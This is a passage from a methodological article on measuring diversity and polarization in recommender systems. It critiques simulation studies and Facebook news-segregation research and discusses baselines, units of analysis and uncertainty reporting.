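The parameter β is the strength of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what fits one's existing preferences. (A further term, left out by default, makes users more lenient or harsher in general.) For an item with a slight match of 0.3, the probability that the user likes it is 0.65 when β is 1 and 0.96 when β is 5, the default. The user's vector then moves towards the categories of liked items and away from those of disliked ones. A mild preference can therefore quickly become a strong one, a mechanism that averaging between friends lacks.

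The researchers started the simulation with data from two review sites where users can mark others as trusted, and with artificial data.

| Data | Users | Items | Categories | Social links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciao | 7,375 | 105,114 | 28 | 111,781 |
| Epinions | 22,164 | 296,277 | 27 | 300,548 |
| Synthetic (default) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The five measures are the category entropy of each user's list, the share of recommended items that closely match the user's preferences (which the study calls accuracy), neighbour distance, top-k similarity, and the variance of pairwise distances, used to measure polarization.

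On the Ciao data, list entropy fell over time and accuracy rose. Neighbour distance generally fell, while top-k similarity and the variance of pairwise distances rose, so linked users became more alike as the population split. Stronger confirmation bias increased both effects, as did giving more weight to social contacts.

As personalization increased, final neighbour distance first fell and then rose, while top-k similarity and the variance of pairwise distances first rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that moderate personalization draws users towards a few dominant interests, while very strong personalization scatters them. An experiment that compared only random and fully personalized recommendations could miss the peak in similarity and variance.

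The study also includes a proof that lists must become less diverse and users more alike. The proof guarantees that users keep becoming more alike only if they already lean strongly enough towards the largest category. It also assumes that recommendations use no social information, so it does not explain the effects of the social network.

#### More items and more links

In the synthetic data, increasing the number of items from 500 to 100,000 raised list entropy. It also raised neighbour distance, meaning linked users became less alike, and top-k similarity, meaning each user's closest matches became more alike. The variance of pairwise distances fell, so the population became less polarized by this measure. Increasing the number of social links from 500 to 200,000 raised both neighbour distance and the variance of pairwise distances, so linked users became less alike as the population became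 more polarized.

Friends on a real service usually have more in common than strangers do. The synthetic links are random, however, so neighbour distance starts out as an estimate of the average distance between any two users. It becomes a local measure only to the extent that linked users later influence each other.

That influence probably weakens as the number of links grows. With 200,000 links, the average user has 200 random contacts, and the average of 200 random preference vectors is nearly the same for everyone. The social part of the recommendations then hardly brings particular friends closer together. The rise in neighbour distance may therefore result from random linking, so it is weak evidence that denser friendship networks keep real friends different.

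#### Four remedies

The researchers tested four changes to the recommender. The first reduces personalization for users with narrow interests, and the second gives dislikes slightly more weight than likes. The third re-ranks the list, penalizing items that resemble those already chosen. The fourth reduces the influence of social contacts whose interests are extreme. The table shows the percentage change from the original system, averaged over 1,000 steps, with Ciao first and Epinions second.

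| Remedy | List entropy | Accuracy | Neighbour distance | Variance of pairwise distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less personalization for narrow users | +6.6 / +6.7 | −2.4 / −3.7 | +8.0 / +2.4 | −9.9 / −2.1 |
| More weight on dislikes | +5.7 / +6.4 | −2.1 / −2.7 | +4.9 / +13.0 | −5.4 / −1.3 |
| Re-ranking for diversity | +15.5 / +7.4 | −0.6 / +3.3 | +1.0 / −3.9 | −1.4 / +0.4 |
| Reweighting social contacts | +5.5 / +11.8 | −7.9 / −4.9 | +6.5 / +31.0 | −10.0 / −12.7 |

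According to these figures, re-ranking raised list diversity most on Ciao but hardly affected polarization on either site. This would be a clear example of a local improvement that doesn't carry over to the population. Reweighting social contacts reduced polarization by 10% and 13%, but it also reduced accuracy the most.

The Ciao figures for re-ranking are doubtful, though. The main results are labelled as using a re-ranking strength of 0.501, and their entropy and accuracy match the study's appendix at that strength. But their neighbour distance of 0.89 and variance of pairwise distances of 0.30 match the appendix at a strength of 0.500, including the standard deviations. At 0.501, the appendix gives 0.97 and 0.27. The researchers seem to have combined two settings by mistake.

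If the appendix is right, re-ranking cut the variance of pairwise distances on Ciao from 0.31 to 0.27, or about 13%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Reweighting social contacts did slightly worse, cutting the variance to 0.28. Only the Epinions results would then support the finding that re-ranking leaves polarization unchanged, and the study gives no second set of results for that dataset.

The re-ranking method is also very sensitive to its strength setting. On Ciao, raising the strength from 0.500 to 0.503 increased list entropy from 1.13 to 1.80. The original system's entropy was 1.20, so this small change determined whether re-ranking made lists less diverse or much more diverse.

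Top-k similarity stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 in the main comparison, close to its maximum of 1. Reweighting social contacts lowered it by only 1%, but this widened the gap to 1 by a fifth to a quarter, so a small percentage change near the maximum isn't necessarily a small effect.

The study's discussion also seems to contradict its results. It lists social information among the things that reduce echo chambers and homogenization. In the experiments, giving social contacts more weight made recommendations less tailored to the individual, which fits the claim about list diversity. But it also lowered neighbour distance and raised the variance of pairwise distances, so by these measures both homogenization and polarization increased.

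### When creators change too

Items in that simulation never change, but people who make videos or write posts respond to their audiences. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) modelled changes in both users and creators in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*. In their model, users move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, while creators move towards users who like their work and away from those who don't.

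They proved that if every creator has at least some fixed chance of reaching every user, and nobody changes too fast, then from almost any starting point all users and creators end up either close to a single position or in two opposite clusters. From almost any state, some sequence of recommendations leads to one of these outcomes, and the system cannot leave it afterwards. Every recommendation has a positive probability, so such a sequence must eventually occur.

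Adding a small share of random recommendations, a common way to increase diversity, satisfies the theorem's main condition, so it cannot prevent the collapse. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the collapse takes, and it could take longer than any platform exists. The evidence that diversity measures make matters worse comes from simulations, not from the theorem.

In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, with 100 users and 50 creators, more uniform recommendations led to faster collapse. When every user sees every creator, all creators have nearly the same audience, so they move in similar directions. Lin and colleagues also tested limiting each user's recommendations to the k most relevant creators.

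| Creators available to each user (k) | Variety of content per user | Average match between content and user | Tendency to polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Tendency to polarization is the average absolute cosine similarity between creators. Creators placed at random would score about 0.27, so with k = 1 they stayed about as varied as at the start. But each user saw only one kind of content. Individual diversity was lowest where creators were most varied, much as in Case A, where each user has a separate speciality.

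The name "tendency to polarization" is misleading, because the measure equals 1 both when creators form two opposite camps and when they all make the same thing. A high value means that creators have collapsed onto one line, so it must be interpreted alongside the average distance between them. In a simulation starting from MovieLens film ratings, Lin and colleagues added a term to the recommender that rewarded variety in each user's list. As they increased the reward, the tendency to polarization rose, which supports the claim that boosting diversity can worsen polarization, at least by this formula. The average distance between creators also rose.

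Lin and colleagues suggest that the average distance rises because the two clusters are closer in size. For 50 creators at two opposite poles, the average distance is 1.02 if they are split evenly and 0.37 if 45 are at one pole. An analyst using only average distance, the most common measure of diversity, would see the more even split as an improvement.

The studies by Lin and colleagues and by Tang, Huang and Sang give different impressions of diversity measures, but they tested different things. Tang, Huang and Sang kept items fixed and measured distances between users, a setup closer to a platform with a stable catalogue, such as a film library. Lin and colleagues let creators adapt and measured the creators, which is closer to a platform where creators watch their audience figures daily.

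The collapse to one line also depends on the rule that disliked content pushes people away, since without it a user could ignore the other side. People may also have tastes that recommendations don't change. When Lin and colleagues held some of each user's preferences fixed, polarization fell, and they suggest that such fixed tastes may explain why real platforms are less polarized than the theorem predicts.

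## How the baseline, the period and the unit of analysis change the result

Two analysts can apply the same formula to the same records and reach opposite conclusions. One may compare people who follow recommendations with people who don't on a single date, while the other tracks one group over time. They may also count different things, such as websites or the separate links on them.

### One simulation, two comparisons

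Barlacchi and colleagues published two linked papers on the feedback loop, in October 2025 and February 2026. Both use the simulation outlined in the first section, with lists of 20 recommended items. The adoption rate is the probability that a user picks from the list instead of choosing unaided. Each run lasts 24 months, with the recommender retrained monthly. The simulation takes the number of items each user chooses each day from real records, so recommendations never make anyone buy more.

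The 2025 paper used Amazon purchases and compared the outcomes at the end of the 24 months. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, the average individual Gini fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, so people spread their purchases more evenly over the items they had bought. Collective diversity fell for most recommenders, by up to 28%. It fell most with LightGCN, which learns from the network linking buyers to products. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items.

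In the 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and added listening histories from the music service Last.fm. They made the same comparison at month 24, but also tracked diversity monthly at each adoption rate.

| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Users and items | 1,021 users, 1,448 items | 366 users, 9,254 artists |
| Individual diversity at month 24, as adoption rises | Small changes, mostly upwards at high adoption | Rises clearly for every recommender |
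| Collective diversity at month 24, as adoption rises | Generally falls | Changes little |
| Individual diversity over time, at a fixed adoption rate | Falls | Falls |
| Collective diversity over time, at a fixed adoption rate | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then levels off |

SpectralCF, another recommender that learns from the network of users and items, changed collective diversity the most. On Amazon, its collective Gini was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. Barlacchi and colleagues tested each recommender's accuracy before the simulation, and the results largely explain this change. SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7% of the Amazon catalogue, or about 25 items. The two other recommenders that concentrated purchases most, DCN-V2 and BPR, covered 4% and 7%, while the remaining five each covered at least 39%. Measuring coverage at the start would have identified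 the three recommenders that most concentrated sales over the next two years.

The two papers also differ on the size of the effect on individuals, although both draw on the same collection of Amazon purchases. The first paper found that the individual Gini fell by 11% to 35%. The second found a "mild" variation, and for some recommenders the Gini rose slightly at moderate adoption rates. The first paper covered customers who bought something every month and mostly retrained on the latest four months of data. The second covered customers who were active in at least three months of each year, and used a longer training window. Neither paper tests which of these differences mattered.

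### Does the recommender cause the decline?

The 2026 paper concludes that the gain in individual diversity is "illusory", because individual diversity falls over time at any fixed adoption rate. But Barlacchi and colleagues report a similar decline at every adoption rate, and the rates in the study include 0. If diversity also falls when nobody uses the recommendations, the recommender can't be the main cause.

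Invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose the average individual Gini develops as follows:

| | Month 1 | Month 24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adoption | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Full adoption | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

Along the bottom row, diversity falls sharply under the recommender. In the month-24 column, diversity is higher among the recommender's users than among the others. Both readings are accurate, but only the comparison down the column isolates the recommender's effect, because the two groups have lived through the same 24 months. The Gini would have to rise faster in the bottom row than in the top one to show that recommendations narrow people's choices over time. The iTunes study by Hosanagar and colleagues needed a control group for the same reason.

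Diversity can fall without recommendations because the simulated shoppers' own choices create a feedback loop. When they choose unaided, most of the items they consider are current best-sellers or things they have bought before. The formula for their choices also multiplies an item's popularity by the user's Gini coefficient, so popular items attract users more strongly when their past purchases are more uneven. The "no recommender" condition therefore depends on assumptions about how people shop, and different assumptions could produce a different trend.

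Some of the decline may also come from the formula. The individual Gini covers every purchase in a person's history, so the counts presumably accumulate from month to month. Suppose a shopper buys coffee every month, plus one product they have never bought before. Their behaviour never changes, but their Gini does:

| Months of history | Different products bought | Gini over all purchases so far | Gini over the latest month |
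|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 24 | 25 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 30 | 31 | 0.47 | 0 |

After t months the shopper has bought coffee t times and t other products once each, which gives a Gini of (t − 1)/(2(t + 1)). This climbs quickly and then flattens towards 0.5. The simulation starts with six months of real purchases and ends at month 30, so this shopper's Gini would rise from 0.36 to 0.47, and their purchases would appear to narrow even though they try something new every month. The Last.fm curves have the same shape. The Amazon curves are closer to a straight line, so accumulation probably doesn't fully explain them.

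The appendix to the 2026 paper plots individual item coverage, the share of items each person has consumed, at adoption rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Coverage is a useful check on the Gini, but if it is also a running total, it can't fall, and the useful comparison is with how quickly it grows at an adoption rate of 0. A new analysis could avoid this problem by computing diversity separately for each month, using the same number of purchases for each person.

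The comparison at month 24 also has a weakness. On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered the individual Gini, but each artist ended with almost the same number of listeners as before. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore interpret the change as people dividing their plays more evenly among artists they already knew, rather than exploring new ones.

The evidence on collective diversity is stronger. The collective Gini covers the whole catalogue, so newly bought items don't change the set of items it is calculated over. On Amazon, concentration also rose faster at first when more people followed the recommendations, whereas a trend caused only by the passing of time would not depend on the adoption rate.

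### What the output is compared with

The simulation's baseline was a population without recommendations. Other studies use a random recommender, a list of best-sellers, an "ideal" recommender or the platform's previous system. The four-user service shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose its new recommender produces Case C, the two camps, in which users receive four different items in total.

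| Baseline | Assumed output | Different items shown | Case C, with 4 items, looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller list | Case B | 2 | Twice as varied |
| Previous system | Case D | 4 | Unchanged |
| No recommender | Everyone finds N1 and one item from their own speciality | 5 | Slightly less varied |
| Random recommender | Two random items each | 5.5 on average | Less varied |
| Ideal recommender | Case A | 8 | Half as varied |

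All five comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions.

Comparing personalized recommendations with a best-seller list, as the Spotify experiment did, shows whether personalization spreads attention more widely than giving everyone the same suggestions. It can't show whether the platform would be more diverse with no suggestions at all.

A baseline with **no recommender** answers that question, but it is hard to arrange. A shop can leave the recommendation panel empty, as the Canadian retailer did. A news feed has to put its posts in some order, so the closest substitute is usually a chronological feed, which favours accounts that post often. In a simulation, the researcher has to assume what people would do without recommendations.

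**A random recommender** shows how much repetition occurs by chance alone for the given numbers of users, slots and items. This helps calibrate a measure, but a system can score lower on diversity than random recommendations simply because it finds things people like.

Chaney and colleagues used an ideal recommender as their baseline, which shows how far the real system departs from what people want. This baseline exists only in simulations, and under it, identical lists for people with identical tastes count as a perfect result.

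**The previous system** is the baseline when a platform tests an update. It is the easiest baseline to obtain but gives the narrowest comparison, since it measures only the difference between two versions. If both versions concentrate attention on the same few items, the test shows no difference. People also carry over habits and followed accounts from the old system, as they did in the X experiment.

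A study with two baselines is much easier to interpret than a study with one. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, for example, collaborative filters led to more varied choices than a best-seller list did, but less varied choices than having no recommender. Reporting only one of these comparisons would mislead readers.

### Averages over unlike users

Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) also split customers by how much they had bought in the training data. The top 10% were heavy buyers, the bottom 10% light buyers and the rest medium buyers. For NeuMF and LightGCN, the recommenders with the most contrasting results, almost all the gain in individual diversity came from medium and heavy buyers. The diversity of light buyers hardly changed at any adoption rate.

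The paper suggests that the models had too little information about light buyers to make useful recommendations. The measure may also have contributed, because someone who has made six purchases, two of one item and one each of four others, already has a Gini of 0.13, which recommendations can't lower much further. An analyst could separate these explanations by sampling the same number of purchases from heavy and light buyers and recomputing the gain.

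The study included only people who bought something every month, so even its light buyers were regular customers. On a platform with many occasional visitors, the average effect could be much smaller than the paper's 11% to 35%, even if the effect on each type of customer were the same.

Changes in who uses a service can also move the average, even when no individual's choices change. Suppose 100 regular users have an average category entropy of 2 bits, and 100 newcomers, who each try only a little, join with an average of 0.5 bits. The platform's average drops to 1.25 bits, although nobody's choices have narrowed. An analyst can avoid this by following the same people throughout or by reporting newcomers separately. In the Spotify experiment, new listeners distorted the average in the opposite direction.

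Averages weighted by activity have a different drawback. A measure that pools all clicks gives a person who opens 500 links as much weight as 500 people who open one link each, so it describes the typical click well but may describe the typical user poorly. This matters a lot for news, because the most active readers are often the most partisan.

### Websites or single links

The choice of unit has its clearest consequences in research on political news. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, the 2023 study by González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, measured segregation twice, once for web domains, such as nytimes.com, and once for URLs, the addresses of single pages. It used an index that compares the audiences conservatives and liberals find themselves in. If $C_a$ and $L_a$ are the numbers of conservative and liberal visits to source a, and C and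 L are the totals, then

$$S = \sum_a \frac{C_a}{C}\cdot\frac{C_a}{C_a+L_a} \;-\; \sum_a \frac{L_a}{L}\cdot\frac{C_a}{C_a+L_a}$$

The first sum is the average conservative share of a source's audience, taken over all conservative visits, and the second is the same average taken over all liberal visits. The index is 0 if every source has the same mix of visitors and 1 if no source has visitors from both sides.

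The study's main result was that segregation rose with ranking and again with engagement. Messing (2023) objected in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, that the rise with ranking holds for domains but not for URLs. Segregation was higher throughout when measured by URL than by domain, but it showed no meaningful overall difference before and after Facebook's ranking. Messing, a former Facebook researcher, had co-written an earlier study of the same question.

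Ranking can raise segregation measured by website without raising segregation measured by individual link. For example, two liberals and two conservatives could each see two links. One is an article on a website that only their own side reads. The other is a clip on a video site that both sides use, but where liberals see only liberal clips and conservatives only conservative ones. If the ranking then drops the video links, segregation by website rises because the two sides no longer share a site. Segregation by link stays the same because they had no links in common to begin with.

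| | Segregation by website | Segregation by link |
|---|---|---|
| All links that could appear | 0.5 | 1 |
| After ranking removes the video links | 1 | 1 |

Before ranking, half of the conservatives' links come from a website with an entirely conservative audience and half from one with a mixed audience, for an average of 0.75. The liberals' average is 0.25, so the index is 0.5. Counted by link, the two sides had nothing in common even before ranking, so ranking could not separate them further. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), a longer commentary, Messing suggests that something like this may have happened on Facebook, with links to mixed sites such as YouTube doing worse in the ranking. This is a conjecture, since the published data do not show why those posts fell.

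Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Curation Bubbles* that a source can look moderate either because everyone reads the same stories or because left-wing users share some of its stories and right-wing users share others. They found the second pattern in what 1.6 million Twitter accounts shared in 2017 and 2018, and in what people shared and saw on Facebook between 2017 and 2021.

The unit of analysis also affects the 2023 study's finding of an asymmetry between liberals and conservatives. Its abstract describes a part of the news consumed only by conservatives, with no liberal equivalent. Crooked Timber's *Unbundling and Abundance* (2025) points out that when news is counted by URL, the conservative-only cluster grows, a sizeable liberal-only cluster appears, and the middle of the distribution disappears.

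#### Why smaller units give higher numbers

Some of the difference between domain-level and URL-level results is arithmetic. The index S is the variance of the sources' conservative shares, weighted by visits, divided by the highest value that variance could take. Splitting a source into parts can never lower this variance, just as splitting a category can never lower entropy. A study will therefore find at least as much segregation by URL as by domain, so only the size of the gap is informative.

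Chance differences also inflate S when units are small. If conservatives and liberals make equal numbers of visits and each link gets n visitors at random, S averages about 1/n. Links with 100 visitors would average about 0.01, links with five visitors about 0.2, and links with one visitor would always give 1. Facebook's records are large enough that this matters little. In a browsing panel with a few thousand people, chance could produce most of the measured segregation.

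The smallest unit isn't necessarily the best one, because two links can lead to the same text. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, found one Associated Press article that ABC News, Business Insider, NBC News and the *New York Post* had all published word for word. Its segregation index was 0.10 when it was counted as four links, because the outlets had different readers, but would be 0 if it were counted as one text. The text is the better unit if the concern is that people can't discuss the same events, and the link is better if the concern is that they never meet the other side in a comment section.

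Braghieri and colleagues report that 0.10 is 21% of the exposure figure in the 2023 study, and that a similar measure for shares, 0.19, is 35% of its engagement figure. These percentages imply that the 2023 study's index was about 0.48 for exposure and 0.54 for engagement. Both values are high, and the increase from exposure to engagement is small compared with the segregation already present in what people saw.

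#### The same comparison with the content of the articles

The segregation index depends only on who reads what, so it can be high even if all the articles are neutral. Braghieri and colleagues tested whether Republicans and Democrats read differently slanted news. They trained a language model on experts' ratings and used it to score about a million articles that the 100 or so largest American outlets published in 2019, on a scale from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Their polarization index is the average slant of the articles Republicans consume minus the average for Democrats, divided by the length of the scale. They calculated it once with each article's own slant and once with the average slant of its outlet.

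| Facebook activity, 2019 | Polarization by article | Polarization by outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Clicks | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Shares | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Measuring slant by outlet misses about a third of the polarization in clicks and almost half in shares, because 70% of the variation in slant is within outlets. The rows are in the same order in both columns, so the finding that people share more partisan news than they see doesn't depend on the unit. When Braghieri and colleagues gave each article the average slant of its topic, the index for clicks fell to 0.01, because Republicans and Democrats were reading about the same topics in articles with different slants.

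The definition of a partisan matters about as much as the unit of analysis. The figures in the table refer to registered Democrats and Republicans, whose numbers the researchers had to estimate from Facebook's labels. When they used those labels directly, the index for clicks was 0.27 instead of 0.16, probably because Facebook's "liberal" and "conservative" groups contain more people with strong views.

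Braghieri and colleagues also used browsing records for 1,613 registered voters to compare ways of reaching the news. The gap in slant between Republicans and Democrats was 0.52 points on a five-point scale when a visit began on social media and 0.50 when it began on an outlet's homepage. Within the same outlet, the gap was 0.12 for social media and 0.01 for homepages. An analyst who compared only the total gaps would conclude that social media made no difference, and one who assigned each article its outlet's average slant would miss the within-outlet gap, the part most specific to social media. The 0.12 estimate is uncertain, significant only at the 10% level.

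### An average of opposite effects

González-Bailón and Lazer replied to Messing's letter that the overall result by URL combined different kinds of posts. Ranking increased segregation in links shared by users and pages, and greatly reduced it in links from Facebook groups. Messing accepted that there were traces of the increase but considered them small. Neither side disputes that the effects had opposite signs. They roughly cancelled out in the mix of posts people had in 2020, so the URL analysis doesn't show that ranking had no effect on segregation. If Facebook had shown fewer posts from groups, ranking might have increased segregation overall.

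They also disagreed about the baseline. The 2023 study compared what people saw with everything that could have appeared in their feeds. An experiment published alongside it, with about 23,000 users, compared Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed. Messing notes that the ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. González-Bailón and Lazer reply that, for posts in general, the same experiment found more like-minded content under the ranking. These findings are compatible because the first covers only political content and the second covers all posts. The experiment can't show how the ranked feed differs from everything that could have appeared, because the chronological feed contains only the newest posts.

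### The same platform in other years

A platform changes while researchers study it. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) followed American users' monthly engagement with 1,231 news domains from January 2017 to December 2020. Using the same formula throughout, they tracked the gap between the average political leaning of the news that liberals engaged with and that of the news that conservatives engaged with. The gap widened at two points rather than steadily, and they link both to major updates of the News Feed.

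Engagement with news rose at the first of these shifts and fell at the second. A researcher with data only from around the first shift would have found that engagement and ideological separation grow together, and one with data only from around the second would have found the opposite. The timing of Facebook's updates fits the idea that they caused the shifts but doesn't prove it, because the political news was changing too.

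To limit the amount of data, Fraxanet and colleagues counted engagement with a link only for the first three months after it appeared. They also tried limits of six and twelve months and got the same results, as one would expect when about 70% of engagement comes in the first two months.

Short experiments are more exposed to such changes, even with random assignment. Fraxanet and colleagues note that Facebook made emergency "break-glass" changes to its feed in 2020, during the chronological-feed experiment. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but the group with the standard ranking was using the emergency version of it, so the measured difference between the groups may not be the difference in an ordinary month.

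## Choosing a set of measures and reading them together

Changing the unit, baseline or period can reverse a finding, so an analyst who chooses them after seeing the data can find support for almost any conclusion, even in good faith. Five measures, three baselines and two category schemes make 30 comparisons. If there were no real effects, an average of one or two would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold. It is safer to settle the choices in a fixed order before computing anything.

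### Start with the harm

"Too little diversity" is too vague to measure. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, found the same problem with "popularity bias", the tendency of recommenders to favour popular items. They use a framework from measurement theory that separates a general concern, its precise definition, the formula that implements the definition, and the resulting numbers. Researchers use "popularity bias" to mean at least three things: the recommended items are popular on average, recommendations concentrate on a few items, or a user's recommendations are more or less popular than what that user normally chooses. If a listener plays only chart hits and is recommended only chart hits, the recommendations are biased under the first definition but not the third.

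The next step is to check that the formula matches the definition. One formula for the mismatch sorts items into three popularity bands and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a user's history and their recommendations. Schirmer and colleagues point out that this divergence doesn't show the direction of the mismatch. A fan of obscure music who gets hits can score the same as a fan of hits who gets obscure music, so the formula can't be used to test the claim that a service pushes hits.

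News editors often have a civic goal. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity (variety of any kind) from normative diversity (variety that serves a social aim, such as including minority voices). An editor with that aim has to identify whose voices appear in the articles, because topic entropy can be high even if every article quotes the same officials.

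A usable statement of harm might be "the app shows the same few songs to people with different tastes". From this, the analyst knows to use exposure data and to measure mainly how similar the recommendations are between users with different tastes. A concern about what people listen to would require consumption data, and a concern that their tastes have changed would require a survey or another record of preference that does not come from the recommender's own estimates.

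### Pick measures that can disagree

One measure for each level is usually enough, provided that each comes with the figure needed to interpret it.

| Question | Measure to start with | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| How varied is one person's list or history? | Category entropy per user, averaged | Distinct items per user over the period |
| How widely does the system spread attention? | Gini coefficient over the whole catalogue | Coverage |
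| How alike are any two users? | Mean Jaccard index over all pairs | Length of the lists or histories |
| How alike are neighbours? | Top-k similarity, or neighbour distance if users have social links | The same measure for random pairs |
| Has the population split into groups? | Variance of pairwise distances | Mean distance and number of clusters |

For lists of equal length, the Herfindahl index and the average overlap between users give the same information, so only one is needed. The Gini coefficient is more useful than the Herfindahl index alongside the Jaccard index because it depends more on how much of the catalogue gets little or no exposure.

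Comparing neighbours with random pairs shows whether neighbours have grown alike only because everyone has. For example, the distance between neighbours might fall from 0.60 to 0.50. If the distance between random pairs falls from 0.90 to 0.75 over the same period, both have fallen by a sixth and the whole population has converged. If the distance between random pairs stays at 0.90, the convergence is limited to neighbours.

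*Understanding the Information Cocoon* argues that most studies rely on one or two indicators from a single perspective. It combines measures of each user's topics with measures of communities in the network that links readers to articles, such as the balance of links inside and outside each community. An algorithm finds those communities and can find some even in a random network, so the network measures also need to be compared with the same measures on such networks.

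### Fix the baseline and the period

The analyst should write down the baseline, the dates and the group of users in advance, and follow the same users throughout.

Even a randomized experiment may lack a clean baseline. Pappalardo and colleagues note that the choices of users in the treatment group can affect users in the control group. For example, if a shop retrains one recommender on everyone's purchases, a product that becomes popular among treated users will start to appear in the control group's lists too, making the two groups look more alike than they should. Training a separate model on each group's data limits this effect.

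### Report uncertainty and sensitivity

*Not All Is Lost* (2026), a paper on personalization models, describes a common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval. The analyst draws users at random with replacement, keeps each drawn user's records together, and recomputes the measure. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. The records stay together because 50 clicks by one person are not 50 independent observations.

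Resampling users with replacement suits averages over users, such as entropy, but needs care with other measures. Each resample leaves out about 37% of users and includes others more than once. For top-k similarity, about 63% of the drawn users would have an exact copy of themselves in the sample, which would make users look more alike than they are, so the analyst should ignore pairs made of a user and their own copy. Coverage comes out too low because the sample contains fewer different users. For coverage and the Gini coefficient, it is safer to draw repeated random subsets without replacement, with equal numbers of users from each system.

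In a simulation, the analyst has to repeat the whole run, because the users influence one another through the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) averaged five runs of each setting, and Anwar and colleagues ran each setting 15 times. According to *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), most studies of recommenders report a single run, although the random starting values can change the results. It also reports that different software packages can give significantly different results for the same algorithm with matching settings.

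The analyst should also repeat the calculation with other list lengths and category schemes. If we keep only the first item of each list in Case D, the users have N1, S1, M1 and F1. The overlap disappears and the ring looks like four separate specialists, while Case C still has two camps.

A finer category scheme can also shrink the differences between systems. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) compared recommenders that work from short browsing sessions. The diversity scores of two of them differed by 0.68 on a dataset with 995 categories and by 0.32 on one with 11,558. The study attributes this to the finer categories, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

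### Four patterns and what would confirm them

| Change in the measures | Example | Likely meaning | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity up, collective diversity down, similarity over all pairs up | Case A to Case B | Convergence on the same hits | The top items gain new users, including users with different earlier tastes |
| Individual diversity down, collective diversity up, similarity over all pairs down | Case B to Case A | Separate niches | Users' niches match, or fail to match, tastes they reported independently |
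| Neighbours closer, all pairs farther apart, polarization up | One shared hit to Case C | Camps | A few stable clusters, with neighbours more alike than in a null model |
| Neighbours closer, all pairs closer | Case D to Case B | General convergence | Users who started in different clusters also grow closer |

The best check for whether users are converging on the same hits is the number of different people who use each top item, because sales of a hit can also grow when its existing buyers buy more. In the Amazon simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, the most popular products gained buyers while others lost them. With SpectralCF, purchases of coffee, the top product, were 36% higher when shoppers followed 80% of recommendations than when they followed 20%, while purchases of an electrical outlet were 86% lower. A null model that preserves item popularity would hide this convergence.

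**Separate niches.** Moving from Case B to Case A reverses all the changes. This pattern may reflect good recommendations. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, a recommender that showed users the true quality and genre of every item narrowed each user's consumption and made users differ more from one another than they did with no recommender. The analyst therefore has to ask users what they want, to distinguish a niche they would choose from one that the system built around a few early clicks.

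**Camps.** Suppose each of the four users starts with N1 and a second item that nobody else has. Any two users share half their items, so the mean distance is 0.5 and the variance of the distances is 0. If the service then moves to Case C, each user has exactly the same items as one other user, the mean distance rises to 0.67 and the variance rises to 0.22. Camps can also form without raising the mean distance, which is the same in Cases C and D.

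If neighbours are defined by social links, the analyst should keep the original links fixed. A claim about opinion camps also needs survey data.

**General convergence.** From Case D to Case B, top-1 similarity rises from 0.5 to 1, and the mean distance and its variance fall to 0. If the variance rises instead, a few people may not have converged, as in the run of Axelrod's model.

### Reading RecLoop

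RecLoop, published by Yang and colleagues in June 2026, is a simulation that uses a language model to play the shoppers. It measures exposure, meaning the five products in each shopper's list. It has no baseline without recommendations, because every shopper must pick one of the five products in each of the 15 rounds. Readers can only compare the four recommenders with each other, and each recommender's first round with its last.

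| Recommender | Office products, final Jaccard | Toys and games, final Jaccard | Toys and games, Gini in round 1 | Toys and games, Gini in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

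#### Office products, where the measures agree

SASRec ended with the most overlap between shoppers and the highest Gini coefficient (0.993), and its coverage shrank fastest. OneRec ended with the least overlap, the lowest Gini (0.966), and the highest item coverage.

The two Gini values look close because both are near the maximum. With 2,420 products, a Gini of 0.993 is equivalent to showing 17 products equally often and the rest never. A Gini of 0.966 is equivalent to showing 82. By this reading, OneRec spread its exposure about five times as widely.

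Category entropy fell under all four recommenders. Under SASRec, individual and collective diversity both fell and shoppers became more alike. This combination matches none of the four patterns in the table. The equivalent on the four-user service would be everyone ending up with N1 and N2.

#### Toys and games, where they part

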